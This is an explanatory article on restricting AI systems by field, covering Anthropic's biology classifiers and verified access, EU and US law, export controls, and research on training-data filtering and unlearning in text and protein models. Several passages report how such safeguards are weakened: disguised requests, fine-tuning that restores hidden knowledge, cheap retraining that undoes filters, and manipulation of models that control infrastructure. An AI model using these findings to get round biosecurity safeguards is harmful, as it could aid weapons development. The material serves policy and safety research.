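# Restricting AI systems by field: access limits for sensitive research and critical infrastructure

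## What does it mean to close a field to an AI system?

A domain restriction is a rule or technical measure that keeps an AI system out of a specific area of knowledge or activity, or allows it in only under certain conditions. The domain may be a science such as virology, a skill such as breaking into computer networks, or a task such as running a power grid. The issue arises mainly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from text on nearly every subject, so a company that releases one for office work also releases whatever it has learned about pathogens.

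In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released a model, Claude Fable 5, with almost all of biology closed. Users who asked about a biological subject got their answer from a less capable model, which the company calls a fallback. Anthropic closed the field because, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and the company found in its assessments that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. In August Anthropic reopened everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and educational biology, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed closed.

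### Four things a restriction can limit

Suppose a university laboratory wants an AI agent to plan its experiments on a respiratory virus. An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, accounts or machines as well as answering questions. Closing virology to that agent could mean four different things.

Developers could close a field such as virology by removing material about it from the text they train a model on, a method called data filtering. The laboratory's agent might then write a decent timetable and budget but have little information about the virus beyond what the scientists gave it. This gap is the same for every user, so the developer would need a second model to fill it only for a trustworthy laboratory.

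A developer can also close a field by preventing a model that has the relevant knowledge from answering. In Fable 5, a safety classifier, which is a smaller automated system that detects requests or answers in a restricted domain, sends a laboratory's virology question to Opus 5, an Anthropic model with less biological capability. The scientists may still get a plan, but a weaker one. Because the classifier responds to the content of the exchange, it may not distinguish an experienced virologist from an anonymous stranger.

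A restriction can also depend on who is using the system and for what purpose. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) imagined a developer that doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis. Instead of removing medical text from the training data, the developer could vet its users and turn away anyone who wants to use the model for diagnosis. Anthropic now does something similar for biology. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released together at the start of September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos. This is called verified access, which means lighter restrictions for users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. The laboratory could apply, but Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of US organisations at its release,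 so a group in Lyon would have had to wait.

Closing a field can also mean limiting the tools an agent can use. An agent can write a plan for an experiment, but it can't order supplies or run the experiment unless someone connects it to a supplier's ordering page or a pipetting robot. Anthropic recently previewed a Model Hardware Standard through which Claude operates laboratory equipment directly. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents from domain-specific ones by the range of tasks they support, and their tools differ accordingly. An airline's customer-support agent may look up tickets and issue refunds, but it cannot access the internet or run arbitrary code. A laboratory could apply the same principle, called least privilege, by giving its agent only the permissions its task needs. The agent could read sequence data and draft protocols,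 but it would have no access to an ordering account or laboratory machines. A person could still carry out the agent's protocols by hand.

The developer sets the limits on what a model knows, what it will answer and who can use it, while the laboratory decides much of what its agent can access. Another weakness of limits on answers and users is that they hold reliably only while the developer keeps the model on its own computers. Shevlane based his case for "structured access" on this point. Under structured access, people interact with an AI system in controlled ways but never get a copy of it. One precedent he cited came from biology, where laboratories that print DNA to order must screen customers' requests because the same service could supply a weapon-maker. His early AI example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached over the internet while the company monitored them and could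 cut them off. Shevlane called structured access an emerging paradigm in 2022, and Anthropic now distributes Mythos this way.

An open-weight model is different because the developer has published its parameters, so anyone can run and alter it. If the laboratory downloads such a model, nobody vets the laboratory or reads its requests. Even a gap in the model's knowledge may not last. Shevlane notes that users can retrain a published model to learn a capability that the developer deliberately avoided.

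### From a ban to a human in charge

Restrictions also differ in strictness. Some are outright bans, which apply however good the reason for an exception. Shevlane reports, for example, that a number of US cities have forbidden their police to use facial recognition. A milder restriction opens the field only to those who pass a test, as Anthropic does when it opens virology to life scientists it admits to Mythos. A duty to keep a human in charge seems milder still. The AI system may work in the field, but a person makes the decision. Anthropic's Claude Security, for example, scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches, which a human then reviews. In a laboratory, the agent could design the experiment, but a virologist would have to approve it before anyone thawed a sample.

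How much protection a human in the loop gives depends on what that person does. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects that developers have used the "human in the loop" to shift accountability and skip further safety measures, often without saying what the human is there for. The roles she lists range from correcting the system to serving as a "warm body". A virologist who signs forty protocols in one afternoon probably adds little protection, whatever the rule was meant to achieve.

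### Limits that follow other lines

Many limits on AI systems apply regardless of field. A developer may withhold a whole model because of its overall capability. In 2019 OpenAI at first shared only the smaller versions of GPT-2, believing they would write less convincing fake news. Those versions were also worse in general, so Shevlane considers model size a very imprecise control. Mythos is a mixed case. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes Anthropic as deliberately restricting access to Mythos 5, apparently as a whole model, because of its advanced cyber and biological capabilities. The public can use the 5.1 version under the name Fable, with the sensitive parts of those fields closed, so the effect is close to a restriction by field.

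Restrictions by country apply regardless of subject matter. Under the rule in Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), a firm loses access if companies with headquarters in an unsupported region, such as China, own more than half of it, whatever the firm works on. Governments can impose similar restrictions, and more abruptly. On 12 June 2026 a US directive barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to switch both models off for all its customers to comply. This blocked questions about French grammar as well as questions about influenza. Fable 5 came back about two weeks later, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

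A rule may instead forbid a single harmful act wherever it occurs. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3, for example, disallowed spam on any subject. A domain restriction starts to resemble this kind of rule as it becomes more precise. Fable 5.1 may search software for vulnerabilities but may not write exploits, the programs that take advantage of them, so cybersecurity is only partly closed to it. Forbidding only the harmful act seems sensible in other fields too, but it is difficult in biology, where the harmful act and the useful one can look the same.

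### Dual use and the missing boundary

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's examples are live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash in humans. The laboratory's plan might include growing its virus to see whether a compound stops it, and someone with harmful intentions could ask for help with that step in much the same words. Anthropic adds that sophisticated adversaries know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The company therefore drew its boundary to include some harmless requests, and accepted that its safety classifier would block them as false positives.

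Shevlane had already argued that developers cannot escape the problem by publishing only some of the information about a system, because there is no "sweet spot" at which users know enough to achieve only the beneficial ends. He also described AI as dual-use on two levels, since people can put a system directly to good or bad use, and they can also modify a system that its makers designed only for good.

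A safety margin around virology requires a definition of where virology begins, and the design of a general-purpose model doesn't provide one. As *AI Model Registries* (2024) points out, developers train a language model to predict the next word, which reveals little about what people will use it for. That objective does not distinguish virology from cell biology, or either of them from a novel about an epidemic. Lists of fields do not settle the boundaries either. Khlaaf offers seventeen sample application domains for AI systems, and the laboratory's request fits under human health, science, and arguably security and defence. She compares the situation with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no standard procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She argues that a model without a defined range of operation cannot be assessed for risk at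 all, because it has too many possible applications.

People decide where the boundary of a closed field lies, and they can move it. Anthropic moved its own within about two months by rewriting the rules its classifier learns from and retraining the classifier. Most people affected by such decisions have no part in them. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, warn that classifiers can block too much or too little, and that filtering keeps researchers in the affected fields from using the most advanced systems. They also argue that these researchers have no adequate substitute, because nearly half of the papers in their corpus since 2023 use a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. However, the corpus consists of language processing papers, so it is weak evidence of how much virologists depend on the same three firms.

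### Precedents from cars and medical devices

Engineers of self-driving vehicles drew boundaries of this sort earlier, using the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in a British standards body's vocabulary, defines this as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". The conditions can include place, time of day, weather and type of road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft of the first global rules for driverless vehicles requires manufacturers to describe this domain, including lighting and other road users. A United Nations forum adopted the rules in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* adds that the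 vehicle must also detect when the conditions no longer hold, then hand control back to a human driver or bring itself to a state of minimum risk.

Khlaaf proposed applying the concept to AI systems in general, so that developers would first state where a system is meant to work and then look for hazards there. The fit is imperfect, because an operational design domain lists where a vehicle may go and rules out everywhere else, whereas a restriction on a chatbot usually names a few closed fields and leaves the rest open. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, the summary of a standard on the subject, describes the domain of a "level 5" vehicle, one that drives itself everywhere, as unlimited. A general-purpose model is released with a roughly similar domain, minus some exceptions. A self-driving car stays off icy roads because it may drive badly on them, whereas Fable 5 is kept away from virology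 because it may perform too well. Limits based on a user's purpose are also harder to apply than limits based on weather, since a car can sense rain but nothing in a typed request reliably shows why its author wrote it.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing or treating disease. This "intended purpose" is defined by what the maker states on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and in the clinical evaluation. *When is Software a Medical Device?* (2022) observes that the definition does not cover how people actually use the software or how the maker designed it.

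A general-purpose chatbot easily falls outside the law on medical devices. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers a medical purpose difficult, if not impossible, to prove for a product like ChatGPT, and notes that such products often carry disclaimers advising users to see a real doctor. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds it unclear how the regulation applies to language models without a clear medical purpose. A disclaimer can thus help keep a product outside the law without changing its answers about chest pain. Similarly, a sentence in the terms of use that ruled out virology would not, on its own, stop the laboratory's agent from planning the same experiments as before.

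## Which fields does the law already restrict?

The broadest law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules depend largely on what a system is meant to do. Article 5 bans certain practices. Article 6 and Annex III label other uses "high-risk" and allow them if the companies involved fulfil a set of duties. Neither Article 5 nor Annex III lists virology or offensive hacking.

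### Bans and high-risk areas in the EU

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025. The eight practices it originally banned include scoring citizens on their social behaviour, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring someone's political opinions from biometric data. Several of the bans apply to a technique only in certain settings. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop may use the same software on its customers, but the Act classes it as high-risk and sets conditions on its use. A large company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

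Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. They cover AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. A supplier breaks the ban by selling a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks the ban if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the supplier has not taken reasonable safety measures. The regulation's preamble lists data cleaning, refusal training, content classifiers and usage restrictions as examples of these measures. Developers use much the same tools to restrict access to virology. European law already obliges the developer of a general-purpose image model to build in restrictions, though only against two kinds of content. Under the preamble, developers remain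 free to give a model the underlying technical capability.

High-risk uses, by contrast, stay legal. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes two routes to high-risk status. The first covers AI that is a product under existing EU safety law, or a safety component of one, where the product needs an outside assessment. The second covers the uses in Annex III, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* lists under biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it, among other duties. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

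None of these duties applies yet. Those for Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation moved them to 2 December 2027 and the duties for products to 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

Critical infrastructure is the Annex III area closest to a restriction by field. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI system counts only if it is meant to be a "safety component", a term that the 2026 amendment narrowed. Suppose an electricity company installs one AI system to cut the power when a transformer overheats and another to schedule power stations so that fuel costs fall. The first clearly has a safety function, but the second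 looks like "performance optimisation", which the amendment excludes unless the system's failure would endanger health and safety. A bad schedule might only waste gas, or it might cut power to a hospital, so the classification depends on how far someone traces the consequences. The supplier makes the first judgement. It can also decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, provided that it documents the assessment and registers the system in the EU's public database.

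Older systems get a further exemption. If a supplier lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it may go on selling identical units without taking on the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make such systems comply. The exemption is presumably less useful for an AI agent, whose developer may replace the underlying model several times a year, than for a controller that stays the same for fifteen years.

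### Nuclear weapons and psychotherapy

The AI Act excludes systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so limits on AI in nuclear command have to come from elsewhere. The United States adopted one in section 1638 of its defence act for fiscal year 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the main clause, under which the use of AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on the use of nuclear weapons. The provision is a statement of policy and carries no penalty. ETO AGORA's database entry, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, Section 1638*, classes it as addressed primarily to the government.

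The policy also allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while reserving the final authorisation for humans, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to draft the section. An AI system could therefore warn a president that missiles are on their way, and the president could order a launch a few minutes later based on that warning. A human would have taken the positive action, but with very little to base it on except the machine's output.

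A US Senate committee approved new rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

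US states have gone further in one civilian field, psychotherapy, by barring AI systems from much of the work and setting fines for violations. Under Illinois' Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in 2025, only licensed professionals may offer therapy to the public. They may not let an AI system hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions or detect clients' emotions. A system may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it, and it may do office work such as scheduling. Individuals and companies that violate the Act face a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

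Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, from the same year, bars suppliers from offering an AI system specifically programmed to do the work of a mental health professional, or claiming that a system can provide such care. The penalty is up to $15,000. Both laws are easiest to apply to a product sold as a therapist. A general-purpose chatbot that comforts an unhappy user, but has never been presented as treatment, probably falls outside Nevada's law. It is less clear whether Illinois's law covers it. The EU's rules on medical devices leave a similar gap because they rely on a product's "intended purpose".

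### Export controls

Governments used export controls to restrict sensitive knowledge by field long before AI. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute that studies arms and conflict, describes two ways these controls work. In the first, a government lists items with both civilian and military uses by their technical specifications, and exporters need a licence to send a listed item abroad. The lists also cover software and "technology", meaning the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product.

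Suppose a control list includes a type of fermenter, a vessel for growing microorganisms, above a certain size. The controls also cover software "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using that fermenter. They cover technical information only if it is "required" for the fermenter to reach the listed level of performance. A blueprint for its sealing system might meet that test, but a microbiology textbook would not. Basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain are generally exempt.

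The second way is to control items by their intended use and destination. Under "catch-all" controls, an exporter may need a licence even for an unlisted item, such as an ordinary pump, if it is destined for use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

Both methods are hard to apply to language models. SIPRI considers that basic machine-learning algorithms would rarely pass the "required" test, because they have so many applications. General-purpose models are harder to classify than a model that a company trained on curated data for one weapon system, and SIPRI warns that controlling every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Transfers are also hard to detect. Unlike a fermenter, which passes through a port, a model file moves over the internet, and authorities may need digital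 forensics to prove that it was transferred.

A model's answers are harder still to control. Exporters classify items before shipping them, but an answer does not exist until a user asks for it, so someone would have to apply the "required" test to each reply as the model produced it. A chatbot might explain in one reply how fermentation works, which is in any library, and in the next how to improve the seal on a listed fermenter. Even if each fact in the second reply were already public, it would be unclear whether the exemption covers their combination. End-use controls also depend on the exporter having some idea of what the customer intends, and a developer with millions of users usually has none. A government can avoid these questions by cutting off a whole model, as the US directive of June 2026 did.

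SIPRI suggests that states list certain sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition, and say more clearly which end uses of AI should trigger controls. These changes would help exporters of specialised systems, but would be less useful for a model whose dangerous knowledge is a small part of what it can discuss.

### Prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions

These examples come from only a few legislatures. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen countries, including Brazil, Kenya and Japan. The jurisdictions were chosen because they regulate AI but are not home to a developer of the most advanced models, which excludes the United States and China.

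Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the team searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites. It kept 101 instruments, including laws, guidance, strategies and unpassed bills, that defined general-purpose AI or dealt with risks specific to it. The team then coded each relevant provision from the original text, with AI assistance for much of the work. It recorded a provision as absent only after completing a search. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

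Schwab and colleagues found 127 provisions that prohibit something. They compared these with a list of "red lines", meaning things that AI should never do, from the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and law that met in London in December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on the closed session where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed them. Their proposals fell into seven domains:

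- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
- loss of human control over AI systems
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- offensive cyber capabilities
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

Under the infrastructure proposal, AI could recommend actions to the people running a power grid or water system but could never execute them without human intervention. Participants argued that no safeguard fully protects a language model from manipulation, so anyone who tricks a model that controls a grid may also gain control of the grid. They also expected resistance from governments that fear the economic cost of adopting AI slowly. The Future Society says the individual red lines had notable support but not full consensus.

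Of the 127 prohibitions, 54% fall within six of the seven Athens domains. Schwab and colleagues left out the seventh, defence, where much of the law is unpublished. The domains with the most catastrophic potential have almost no prohibitions. One prohibition deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and none deals with offensive cyber capabilities or autonomous control of infrastructure. Indian guidelines come fairly close to restricting autonomous infrastructure control by calling for human approval of autonomous critical actions, but Schwab and colleagues classified that provision under loss of control. In the EU, Brazil, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, all but one of the prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice.

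The 54% share depends on the list used for comparison. It drops to 43% against the six domains of a related campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, mainly because that list has no category for human rights and justice, so eight of the EU's bans on surveillance practices fall outside it. The Future Society organised the Athens session, helps to lead the campaign and employs one of the mapping's five authors, so the comparison partly measures national law against one organisation's agenda. The finding that almost no rules cover weapons, hacking or infrastructure is more reliable, because it holds under both lists.

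Other laws may still restrict activity in a category that is empty in the mapping. The mapping covers only provisions tied to general-purpose AI, so it leaves out an ordinary criminal law against making biological weapons, which applies whether or not the offender used a chatbot. The EU's high-risk rules will also impose duties on some AI in power and water systems, but they will not prohibit it.

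Article 55 of the EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model falls under this rule if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A code of practice lists help with biological and similar weapons as one of these risks, but as Schwab and colleagues point out, it binds only the companies that sign it. A developer could meet the Article 55 duty by blocking the use of its model for virology, but the article does not require this.

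### Why the gravest risks attract few prohibitions

Schwab and colleagues explain the pattern by legal tradition. Prohibitions are most numerous where a country could build on existing law, such as criminal law or online safety regulation. Legislators who want to ban AI-generated abuse images can extend an existing offence that police and regulators already know how to handle. No comparable body of law governed machines that could explain virology or run a power grid on their own. Laws that promote AI show the same pattern. Global Network Initiative's *"Hard" Governance in AI Deployment* finds that governments have more often required the use of AI than restricted it. Its examples, from India, the United Kingdom and Vietnam, all concern detecting or removing online content.

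Tradition does not explain everything, because biological weapons have had their own treaty for half a century. Several participants at the Athens session wanted to ask courts to apply the prohibitions in that treaty, and in those on chemical and nuclear weapons, to AI. Another likely reason is that legislators respond to harm they can see. The EU added its two newest bans after "nudification" apps had come into wide use and had identifiable victims. An AI-assisted pandemic has had no victims so far, so a legislator who proposes to prevent one must argue from laboratory tests and forecasts. Frequent, moderate harm may deserve attention first, but waiting for identifiable victims, which is reasonable with fake images, is a terrible policy for pathogens.

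In the mapping, 90 prohibitions forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. A ban on a use applies once somebody has misused a system, and it works fairly well where police can find the offender and a court can compensate the victim. To prevent a catastrophe, a law would have to address a model's capabilities before the model is released. That requires a test and a capability threshold, and Schwab and colleagues found no prohibition that sets one. It also requires authority over the developer, which is hard to exercise when the developer is abroad.

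Stricter wording would not necessarily help. Of the 39 absolute bans in the mapping, 27 specify no means of detecting a breach. Conditional bans more often do, because they usually belong to regimes that already have inspectors. A new law that simply forbade AI to assist with biological weapons could, like section 1638, state a clear policy but assign nobody to check compliance.

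## Can a field be left out of what a model knows?

A developer can restrict a field without waiting for a law, starting by filtering the training data. If filtering works for virology, even a clever user or a thief with a stolen copy can get little about the subject from the model. Filtering is most attractive for open-weight models, because their developers can't block questions after release. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI wrote that it had filtered one such model's training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who co-wrote one of the main studies of filtering, complained to Fortune that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about how they train their models. The public evidence therefore comes from a handful of research projects, mostly on models far smaller than the ones companies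 sell.

### From a definition to a trained model

Filtering starts with defining the field, which is difficult for text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) aimed to remove whatever would help a model answer WMDP-Bio, an existing set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. They relied on this set instead of drawing their own boundary. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They chose medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous field because their models were too small to have any dangerous abilities worth removing.

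Next, the developer scores every document. Training sets contain hundreds of millions of them, so the first pass has to use little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model compile a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then searched the training set for those terms. More than 90% of the documents passed this search. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then scored the rest. It was needed to distinguish between documents such as a hygiene leaflet and a paper on airborne influenza, which may both contain "pathogen" and "transmission". The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model.

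A filter that looks accurate on test documents may still fail. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for Anthropic. Their most accurate classifier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, and scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means catching every harmful document and flagging no harmless ones. A much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the team tried it as a second step after the small model. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that their test documents, which a language model had written, did not resemble real training text, and they went back to using the small classifier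 alone.

The developer then sets a threshold and removes the documents that score above it. A lower threshold removes more of the field but also more harmless documents on related subjects. Deletion also leaves less scientific text to train on, so O'Brien and colleagues replaced the deleted documents with others that contained the listed terms but that the classifier had approved.

Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, rather than whole documents. They did this because models can learn a subject from scraps. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases quoted on English web pages. A filter that removes whole documents must either leave such scraps in or discard many useful pages. In their tests, removing tokens instead of documents took away less of the model's knowledge of biology for the same loss in medicine.

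Finally, the developer trains a model from scratch on the remaining data and tests it on the removed field and on neighbouring fields. Researchers usually train a second model on the unfiltered data for comparison. Some test questions can be answered without knowing the field. On the multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

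### How much knowledge filtering removes

The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of two filters dropped every document that the term search had caught, about 8% of the main training set and 9% of the material for the final phase. The milder filter used the classifier in the final phase and dropped about 5% of that material. The filtered models did no better than chance on the biology questions when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. They did somewhat better when shown all the options, but still worse than the unfiltered model. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

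Chen and colleagues report a 33% reduction in harmful capability, but the absolute drop was small. Accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, about three questions in a hundred. The 33% figure is the share of the model's score above the 25% expected from guessing that the filter removed. Scores in ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly, which shows that a filter can separate weapons material from related subjects to some extent. However, the unfiltered model barely knew the subject, so the result is weak evidence about a model as capable in biology as Fable 5.

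There is some evidence that filtering works better as models grow. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, then asked how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. To match the largest filtered model, an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the compute used to train the filtered one if whole documents were removed, and about one seven-thousandth if tokens were removed. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology and not measurably worse in more distant subjects.

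A model can still answer questions about a field that was filtered out of its training data. When asked about health, some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models produced gibberish, including a claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria, and others gave fluent but false answers. A developer would therefore still want to train a filtered model to refuse questions about the missing field. After such training, the model with tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model given the same training. The model with whole documents removed learned poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

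Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on attitudes. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise information, found in a small share of documents, to explain a laboratory technique, but needs no special knowledge to be rude. If they are right, virology is a better candidate for filtering than manipulation or hate speech.

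### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a finished model by training it further. In one common method, the developer trains the model so that its internal activity turns to noise when it reads text from the unwanted field, but stays the same on everything else. A related method, circuit breaking, redirects that activity instead. Both are much cheaper than filtering because the developer doesn't have to train a new model, and both appear to work at first. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice biology questions.

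The knowledge appears to be hidden rather than gone. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on general text unrelated to biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the models trained on filtered data gained none of the missing knowledge. A hospital that fine-tuned an "unlearned" model on its own correspondence might therefore restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

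Filtering also holds up better than protections added after training when someone deliberately retrains the model on the missing subject, but how much better is uncertain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as models protected only afterwards. Rathi and Radford found a similar gap for token removal, where the filtered model needed 13 times as much material to recover the subject as a model made to unlearn it. When they filtered whole documents, as *Deep Ignorance* did, the gap was only 1.5 times. One possible reason is that they removed medicine, which appears in far more everyday documents than weapons-related biology does, so a document filter misses more of it.

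Even if undoing a filter takes ten times as much training, the total may still be small. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on about 300 million tokens of further training, which they admit is not very much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) later estimated, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, that the computing needed to reverse the filter on a protein model costs less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce and hazardous material would be harder to assemble. That is a reasonable defence where the material is scarce, but much of biology's data is free to download.

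### Viruses and protein models

Protein language models learn from chains of amino acids instead of sentences. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein, which can help in designing a vaccine or, potentially, a more dangerous virus. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and some have already left viruses out of the training data. ESM3-open's training data excludes many viral proteins. Evo 2 learns from whole genomes, and its training data excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

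Maiwald and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute and several partners, tested in October 2026 how well this approach works. They trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of a popular model family called ESM-2. Defining the field was easier than with text, because databases record which organism a protein comes from. The team sorted viral proteins into six sets, each inside the one before:

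- all viral proteins and close relatives of them from other organisms
- all viral proteins
- proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes
- proteins from viruses that infect humans
- proteins from viral pathogens of concern
- proteins from influenza A

They trained models without one of the first four sets and compared them with models trained on everything. They tested the models on filling in hidden amino acids, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch each other.

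The larger models trained without viral proteins did worse than unfiltered models on viral proteins in all three tests, and about as well or slightly better on other proteins. The difference grew with model size. Predictions about mutations improved greatly from the smallest model to the largest, but the filtered model improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered one on viral proteins, compared with 99% as much on other proteins.

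Most of the average loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions about mutations hardly changed for the family that includes influenza. This is probably because the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, and a filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned. Still, a developer who looked only at the average could believe it had restricted its model's ability in influenza research when the filter had made almost no difference there.

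The protection did not last either, because further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took less than $80 in rented computing time. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. For now, the skills needed for this retraining are common among biologists. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counted 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found that about one in five was an adaptation of an existing model, most often ESM-2.

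Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and ESM-2 is poor at viruses compared with other protein models. They also measured skill at prediction, and nobody has yet established how a change in those scores affects the danger. They think longer training would have increased the filter's effect. They conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers or governments may also have to control access to the models or the data.

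### Controlling the data instead

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting access to the most hazardous new data before any developer can train on it. Data would be assigned to Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) based on the ability an AI system could be expected to gain from it. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond. Maiwald and Crook, who worked on the protein study, are also co-authors of this paper.

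| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Who gets access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | None of the abilities below (the vast majority of biological data) | Everyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users under managed access | Access logs, alerts for unusual behaviour, download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with an accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that help to trace leaks |
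| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Users with approval for a specific use | A secure research environment |
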